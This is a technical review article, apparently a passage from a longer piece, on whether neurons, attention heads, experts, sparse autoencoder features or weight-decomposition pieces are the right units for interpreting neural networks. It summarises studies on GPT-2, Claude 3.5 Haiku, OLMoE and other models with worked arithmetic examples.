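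This 2022 result covers a small model and one type of sentence. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either of the two names. The heads' labels describe only what they do on this task. An ordinary induction head attending to "went" would predict "went" as the next word, but here the model uses the head's output to locate "John".

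### Several roles in one head

To find a head's other roles, researchers have to look at more varied text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' concatenated outputs, so each learned feature had a direction with one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed the largest share, and estimated that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles.

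A head can produce many features and still have only one job. For example, the autoencoders had hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction", including one for "board", and a head that produces all of them could be following a single rule. So the 90% estimate depends on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together. The researchers also found that heads with the same name can behave differently. Some induction heads mainly respond when a long stretch of text matches an earlier one, while others need only a short match.

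Newer work on larger models also finds a mixture. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that heads appear to have specific functions, but that one head can serve several relations between words. A few "general-purpose" heads helped with different relations, language directions and translation problems. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does.

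### Splitting a head into directions

One way to separate the functions is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input extends along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and produces an output along another direction, u. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. For example, with semicolons separating the rows,

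[2 1; 1 2] = 3 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½].

Suppose this is the W_OV of a head in a model whose stream has two coordinates. The first piece alone turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), and the second alone maps (1, −1) to itself. If (1, 1) represents a name and (1, −1) a verb, the head copies both, although every entry of the matrix contributes to both operations. Deleting the second piece would stop the head from copying verbs but wouldn't affect how it copies names. The method uses the combined matrices W_QK and W_OV, so the arbitrary coordinates inside a head don't affect it.

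Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to GPT-2 small, including its MLP blocks. They gave each piece a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many pieces as possible. On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the pieces gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model.

In head 9.6, one of the name movers, they described three pieces of W_QK:

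- Piece 1 gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times larger than any other.
- Piece 7 separates people from actions. It raised the scores of names by 3.5 on average and lowered those of words such as "went" and "gave" by 4.4.
- Piece 28 favours names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second, while "the" scored 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. The three computations are arithmetically independent, but they could still serve one job. All three belong to W_QK, so their scores add up to a single attention pattern. Favouring names and avoiding verbs both help the head find a name to copy. The preference for the first token may be part of the same job, since Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend there when they have nothing to copy.

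Pieces of W_OV are better evidence of separate functions, because they can add different things to the residual stream. In a task about pronouns, one of the two strongest W_OV pieces of head 9.7 favoured "they" and "their", and the other favoured "he" and "his". Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the activations of gender-related pieces in several heads with values typical of the opposite gender. This changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. When they doubled the strength of the pieces, the figures rose to 100% and 67%.

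The decomposition can't show on its own that a head has several functions, since it would split a matrix of random numbers just as neatly. It also assumes that the functions lie at right angles to each other, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each piece as a subroutine. They tested only GPT-2 small, although *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) used a similar method on Llama-70B to find the parts of W_QK that the model needs to filter a list.

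*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposed the W_OV matrices of attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the five strongest pieces of many heads shared a broad theme. A head can therefore be a reasonable unit for some purposes even if it has separable parts. Other attention computations involve several heads.

### Whole layers

Layers are much coarser units. Studies that remove or compare whole layers can show roughly when a kind of processing happens. One such study from 2024 divided a transformer's layers into four broad stages, starting with assembling words from tokens and ending with sharpening the final prediction. But each stage describes many parts working at about the same depth. *HydraHead* (2026) found that heads in the same layer of Qwen3-1.7B often produce nearly unrelated outputs, and that one layer can contain both heads critical for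 long texts and heads that are replaceable.

Removing layers one at a time can also be misleading. GPT-2 small still performed well on the indirect-object task after Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block except the first. When they removed all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task.

### Experts

The name "expert" suggests that one of the small MLPs in a mixture-of-experts layer might handle medicine and another law. Researchers have also proposed that experts specialise in particular tokens or grammatical patterns.

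In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) take a position in between, arguing that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had a language model describe each expert from the 20 texts where it made its largest contribution to the stream. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others, and it scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts. Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts. The matching expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word, whereas the router didn't select it for 80% of the control sentences. However, being in the top eight is weak evidence of a special role, because this model runs only eight experts per token.

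Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found instead that the average expert covers many topics. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A single-topic expert should have all its features in one cluster, but the average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. They suggest that combining unrelated subjects in one expert is efficient because those subjects rarely occur together and so interfere less. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, which can scatter a single subject across many experts.

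The results are hard to reconcile with experts that each cover one subject, even though one cluster is too strict a standard. A broad subject such as medicine could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also identified a "standing committee" of experts that models use across almost all subjects.

Specialisation by token doesn't explain the pattern either, at least in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The first layer selected largely the same experts both times, but the selections overlapped less in later layers. They explain that the router is a linear function of the stream vector, so tokens with similar vectors are sent to similar sets of experts. Early vectors mostly reflect the token itself, while later ones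 depend more on context. On this account, an expert's specialisation is no easier to interpret than the vectors the router sorts.

The degree of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts had a measurable preference for one language, while in a Nemotron model about a quarter did.

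In studies of OLMoE-1B-7B, Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the texts where its output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues examined everything that helped predict when the model would select it. Their findings may be compatible, because an expert could process many unrelated kinds of token but make a large difference to only a few. Removing experts one at a time and testing the model on both their described tasks and the other text they process would help show whether those tasks are their main jobs.

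## Are features learned from a network's activity better units than its own parts?

Neurons, heads and experts are parts of the architecture, but researchers can instead learn a set of units from the network's activity. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its researchers then decomposed the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which rated the features much more interpretable. Circuits made of neurons have since been found to be about as small as circuits made of such features, so the features no longer have an advantage in compactness. They could still be better units if they match the concepts that a model uses.

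### Rewriting an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f made up mostly of zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, and the matching number in f is that entry's activation. The language model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

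loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to keep f mostly zero.

Here is an invented dictionary of four entries for a layer with three numbers. Every direction has length 1.

- "French": (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "question": (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- "sport": (0, 0, 1)
- "date": (0, −0.6, −0.8)

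Suppose x = (1.8, 2.4, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder measure x along these same four directions, with b_enc and b_dec at zero. The readings are 3, 0, 2 and −3.04, and ReLU turns the last one into zero. Two entries are active, and the decoder returns

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 2).

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Dropping "sport" would reduce the penalty by 0.2 but add an error of 4. Lowering both activations by 0.05 would reduce the loss to 0.495. This kind of penalty therefore makes reconstructions slightly too weak. Some later designs replace it with a rule, such as the one in TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

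Such a feature is located by a layer and a direction, or strictly two directions. A row of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and a column of W_dec determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Its number in the dictionary is as arbitrary as a neuron's number in its layer. No component of the model belongs only to that feature. If the dictionary describes the residual stream, the feature also does not show which component put the information there, because the stream carries forward what all earlier layers added.

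### Replacing a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder imitates an MLP block's computation, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the MLP blocks at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, the features at layer ℓ take their input from the stream x_ℓ:

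a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ).

JumpReLU sets anything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ then combines features from that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one.

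A cross-layer feature is not located in a single layer. A feature at layer 5, for example, takes its input there but has a separate output vector for layer 5 and for each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others contribute strongly all the way to the last, and most fall in between.

In one study, cross-layer transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest versions averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively.

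### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact by adding back whatever part of each MLP output the transcoder missed. As in RelP, they also hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed, so the input to each feature, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and the edges are these contributions. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

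The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. One feature on the first path is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6+6 would predict 92. These results support the separation between last digit and approximate size better than they support the exact arithmetic within each path.

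Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't explain why a head attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the main step in an induction head. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

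### Where the replacement differs from the model

Without the added error terms, the replacement is much less accurate. Its reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. Cross-layer transcoders produced with the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) for GPT-2 and a small Llama model account for about 70–80% of the variance in what they reconstruct.

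The effect of such errors is easiest to see in an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of the FLUX.1 [schnell] model with transcoders. The new images kept the overall composition and object placement but differed from the originals in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Adding the error terms guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The match also holds only for the input that supplied the error terms, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. In the graph, error terms affect other nodes, but nothing is shown as causing them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request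 as harmful.

Even a transcoder with no error on its training texts could use a different mechanism from the model, because training rewards it for matching outputs, not for computing them the same way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features at layer 1 that send their output to many later layers, which makes the graph easier to read. However, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder's graph hides it.

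Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. A feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the error-corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

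### Dictionaries of different sizes

In a 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the number of features a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers view the model. If a larger dictionary only gave a finer view of the same features, a large enough one might contain the model's true units. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

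Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding an entry improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the entry should replace its counterparts. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified entries by direction. In GPT-2, they counted an entry as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

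Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On texts where the "make sure" entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. New entries kept appearing at each doubling up to 12,288. The smaller dictionaries therefore lacked some features entirely, rather than just having blurred versions of them. It is plausible that the largest dictionaries are incomplete too, but this is an extrapolation.

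Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can describe any coloured shape using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one entry for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine entries, although they contain no new information.

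The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a first one. The first had 49,152 entries, and the second described each of them as a sum of about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test, a language model received only the descriptions of an entry's parts and had to pick that entry out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of the 1,000 entries tested, compared with 20% for guessing.

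This is good evidence that many entries are not atomic. It doesn't identify the atomic units, because the second autoencoder left about 45% of the variance unexplained and had the same bias toward sparse descriptions as the first. Some features may still be stable across sizes, as most were in the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a broad entry in a small dictionary gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, because the two are easy to recognise and combine. Splitting can go much further. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature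 was active on all twelve.

Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which the model can spell. An entry for the word "short" was active instead. That entry pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main entry did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" entry, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

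The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Describing the word "short" with two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them has an activation of √2 and incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ, with the same perfect reconstruction. Because "short" always starts with S, the entry for "starts with S" can stay inactive on that word without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the entry for the more general feature failed to activate exactly when both were present.

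They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Someone who used a "deception" entry as an alarm could miss cases for which the dictionary has a more specific entry. Absorption can also make a learned unit misrepresent the model, since the model may still use a single "starts with S" feature for all of these words.

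### The random-network control

An interpretable entry might also reflect the text more than the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They tested automatic descriptions of 100 entries from each autoencoder. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, which destroyed the connection between words and activations.

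The input to a random network already has structure, even though the network has learned nothing. If an input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few features in different directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and another is that random networks make activations sparser.

The entries did differ between the two kinds of network. In the random networks, most entries were active on one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In the trained ones, entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract concepts. So autoencoders may still be finding something learned in trained models, but a high average interpretability score is not enough to show it. Researchers also need a null model, a comparison in which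 there is nothing learned to find.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. When they let each dictionary direction turn by no more than 37 degrees from its random starting point, the interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 with normal training. At a typical setting, fully fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and scored around 0.6 instead of 0.73 on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. But 0.6 is still high for directions that have nothing to do with the model. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some combination is likely to work, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the directions involved are units.

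Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when they exist.

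### Useful dictionaries and hierarchical ones

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that simple classifiers trained directly on activations often match or beat autoencoder features when labelled examples are available. In their view, the clearest advantage of autoencoders is finding structure that nobody has labelled. A classifier can only find what its designer thought to look for. Once a dictionary has suggested a concept, researchers can test it by other means.

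Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. For example, a small dictionary may be enough to check what language a text is in, while tracing the recall of a particular fact may need a larger one.

Hierarchical dictionaries are meant to avoid the need to choose one size. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, a 2025 design, the first few entries must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each of a series of larger groups that include them. This discourages absorption. If a general "starts with S" entry didn't activate on "short", the smallest group would have no "short" entry to compensate, and its error would rise. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, the design greatly reduces splitting and absorption but still leaves redundant entries, and its features can differ between training runs.

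Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the hierarchy into the dictionary by giving entries explicit parents and letting a child be active only when its parent is. This rule alone can pair unrelated concepts. For example, a parent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was paired with a child for "Republican" and "Democrat" because the parent was weakly active on those words too. Cao and colleagues therefore also required a parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. On GPT-2 small, their method found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did, and it roughly matched Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption. However, it left more entries permanently inactive, and some pairs still failed the second condition.

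Martin-Linares and Ling worked on stability instead. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B in seven rounds, each time keeping a core of the features that mattered most for the model's predictions and reinitializing the rest. Of about 65,000 features, 197 were in the core after both of the last two rounds. But each round froze the encoder directions of the previous core, so these features remained useful without training having to find them again. Independent training runs would be a harder test of whether the 197 features reflect the model or the training procedure.

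## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

Activations depend on the text as well as the network, which is one reason dictionaries trained on random networks can still produce interpretable features. The weights carry out the computation, and training changes only them. Some researchers therefore try to divide the weights themselves into parts, an approach called parameter decomposition.

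Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may belong to many neurons in several layers. But if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, they argue, a single vector of the same length contains just this fact, and the whole network is the sum of many such vectors. Removing this fact's vector from the weights would change the output on text that calls for the fact, but not on any other text. Such a part would have a location in the network without matching any neuron, head or layer.

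### Splitting a matrix

The smallest example is a matrix with two rows and two columns (semicolons separate the rows):

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3].

On the input (1, 0), the first piece gives (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), so we could remove the second without changing the output. On the input (0, 1), we could remove the first.

Each piece has rank one, which means that it has a single input direction, V, and a single output direction, U, like the pieces into which singular value decomposition splits an attention head. Its output for an input x is U(V · x), so V determines when the piece has an effect and U determines what the effect is. The general form is

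W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ,

and researchers call the pieces parameter subcomponents.

Singular value decomposition cannot produce more pieces than the matrix's rank, because its directions must be at right angles, but parameter decomposition can. For example, the earlier layer compressed three features (French, sport and dates) into two numbers, using a matrix with two rows and three columns, one column per feature. The matrix has rank two, but it splits naturally into three pieces, each containing one column. A French text with no sport or dates needs only the first piece.

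The weights alone don't determine the split. Suppose the matrix [2 0; 0 3] only ever received multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The better division would then be

[2 0; 0 3] = [1 1; 1.5 1.5] + [1 −1; −1.5 1.5],

because each input would again need only one piece. The original division would need both pieces every time. Decomposing weights therefore doesn't remove the influence of the data, since the training texts still determine which division is the most economical.

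### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require four things of a decomposition:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, one can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

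Without the last requirement, the entire network could count as a single part. The third requirement is the most unusual. Suppose we add the pieces [0 0; 5 0] and [0 0; −5 0] to a decomposition of the matrix [2 0; 0 3]. They cancel, so the sum is still correct, and removing both leaves every output unchanged. But on the input (1, 0), removing only one of them changes the second output by 5. Both pieces therefore count as needed on that input, which makes the decomposition worse than one without them.

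The same requirement rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate part for every training text, chosen to give the right output on that text alone, and a final part that makes the total equal the original weights. Each text would need only one part, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the network works. This decomposition fails the requirement because leaving some of the other parts switched on would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model, which they couldn't do if the parts interfered with each other.

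### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues' original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave each part its own copy of every weight, so a decomposition into 1,000 parts took about 1,000 times as much memory as the network. The researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts would be active, and they used gradients to estimate which ones mattered. They tested the method only on toy networks, where it found roughly the expected parts but often made them too small. In two versions of the toy model of superposition, the parts were about 89% and 94% of the correct length.

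*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size parts with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take far less memory. It trained a small predictor for each piece to estimate how much the network needs it on a given input, rather than fixing the number of active pieces. It also replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations, removing the pieces predicted to be unneeded by random amounts during training. On the same two toy models, the pieces now had almost exactly the right length.

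The two versions gave different results on another toy network, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. Both divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. The older version also divided the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, while the newer one divided it into 50 pieces that were active together, as if the whole matrix were a single part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the newer result is correct and attribute the older one to a poor choice for the number of active parts. But they say they had not been sure beforehand what the right answer was, so this network is a weaker test than one with a known solution.

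Random ablations were too weak a test for language models because they seldom included the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition could pass this test even though some permitted ablations made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for those ablations during training.

### Finding needed pieces and damaging ablations

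In the 2026 version, the predictor is a single transformer that takes in the model's activations at every layer. For each piece at each token position, it gives an importance g between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). The piece is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with an importance of 0.6 can vary between 0.6 and 1.

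Training adjusts the pieces and the predictor together. One penalty grows with the difference between the original model's predictions and those of the partly ablated model. Another grows with the importances, since the predictor could otherwise label every piece as needed. Some values of r are random, and others come from a search that repeatedly changes r to increase the error.

An unrestricted search would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Leaving a random selection of them on does little harm, because most of the shifts cancel. But a search could keep only the 500 upward shifts, which would move the output by 5. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same r for a given piece across a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text. They say they don't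 know how robust a decomposition should be.

The 2026 version also penalizes pieces that the model needs often. In some earlier decompositions, one piece took part in two unrelated computations, one when V · x was positive and the other when it was negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. Ignoring constants, the extra penalty for a piece needed s times in a batch is s log₂(1 + s). A piece needed 8 times adds 25.4, while two pieces needed 4 times each add 18.6 in total, so splitting the piece reduces the penalty.

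### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP blocks, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

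The table shows the model's loss with different pieces switched on. The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
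| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model runs with only the needed pieces, the probability it assigns to the correct next token is typically about 20% lower in relative terms. The text it generates still looks similar. But models improve quickly early in training and slowly afterwards, so a small rise in loss can undo most of the improvement from later training.

The most damaging ablations had a much larger effect. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's. The third requirement therefore holds only when the search is fairly weak.

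Bushnaq and colleagues compared their weight pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. For the same number of active units, the weight pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each block's output. This was true for three ways of counting units. However, the weight pieces had the advantage of being trained on the model's final predictions. When transcoders were trained on these too, some did better than the weight pieces. One set of ordinary transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the weight pieces.

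Those transcoders worked well only when they received the original model's activations as input, as they always had in training. When they instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. With the weight pieces, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions, and also when only one block was replaced at a time. This is good evidence that the transcoders had partly learned to produce the right final answer in a different way from the original blocks.

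### A stable number of pieces, but not the same pieces

Weight pieces should resist feature splitting, because the narrower pieces that replaced a broad one would interfere with one another whenever more than one was active. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with four decompositions of the same model, the largest with room for eight times as many pieces as the smallest. All four used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000). In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

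Bushnaq and colleagues also checked how often a feature in a small dictionary had several close matches in a larger one. This happened for 57% of features in ordinary transcoders but only 2.7% of weight pieces. The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a weight piece often has no close match in another decomposition at all. They counted two pieces as matching if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. When they repeated the decomposition with different random starts, a piece's output direction had an average similarity of only 0.48 to its best match in another run.

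| Units compared between random starts | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder features, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, usual training | 0.61 |
| Weight pieces, input direction V | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, output direction U | 0.48 |
| Ordinary transcoder features, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
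| Weight pieces, both directions together | 0.28 |

The scores for weight pieces are well above those before training, which were about 0.13 for a single direction and 0.01 for both together. Still, two runs on the same model typically divide it into noticeably different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider agreement between runs less important than accuracy about the mechanism. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to call any particular piece one of the network's own parts. The steady number of pieces shows that the method does not split them indefinitely, but other sets may still be possible.

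### Attention computations that cross heads

The query matrices of all the heads in a layer are usually stored as one large matrix, and so are the key matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these large matrices, so a single piece can affect several heads. With x and y again standing for the stream vectors at the receiving position and the source, the attention score in head h is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

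score_h = sum of (V_q · x)(U_q^h · U_k^h)(V_k · y).

Here U_q^h and U_k^h are head h's sections of the two output directions. The formula leaves out a rotation that makes the score depend on the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so the same pair of pieces can have a strong effect in one head and a weak effect in another.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would usually be called a previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece, which the model needs on 97% of tokens, and one key piece, which it needs on almost 100%. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable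 effect on average attention to recent tokens.

The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which the model needs on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together, the two pieces direct attention to the most recent of these boundary tokens, at different distances in different heads. The head that attends to the previous token also contributes. A single job can therefore involve several heads, including ones that contribute to other jobs.

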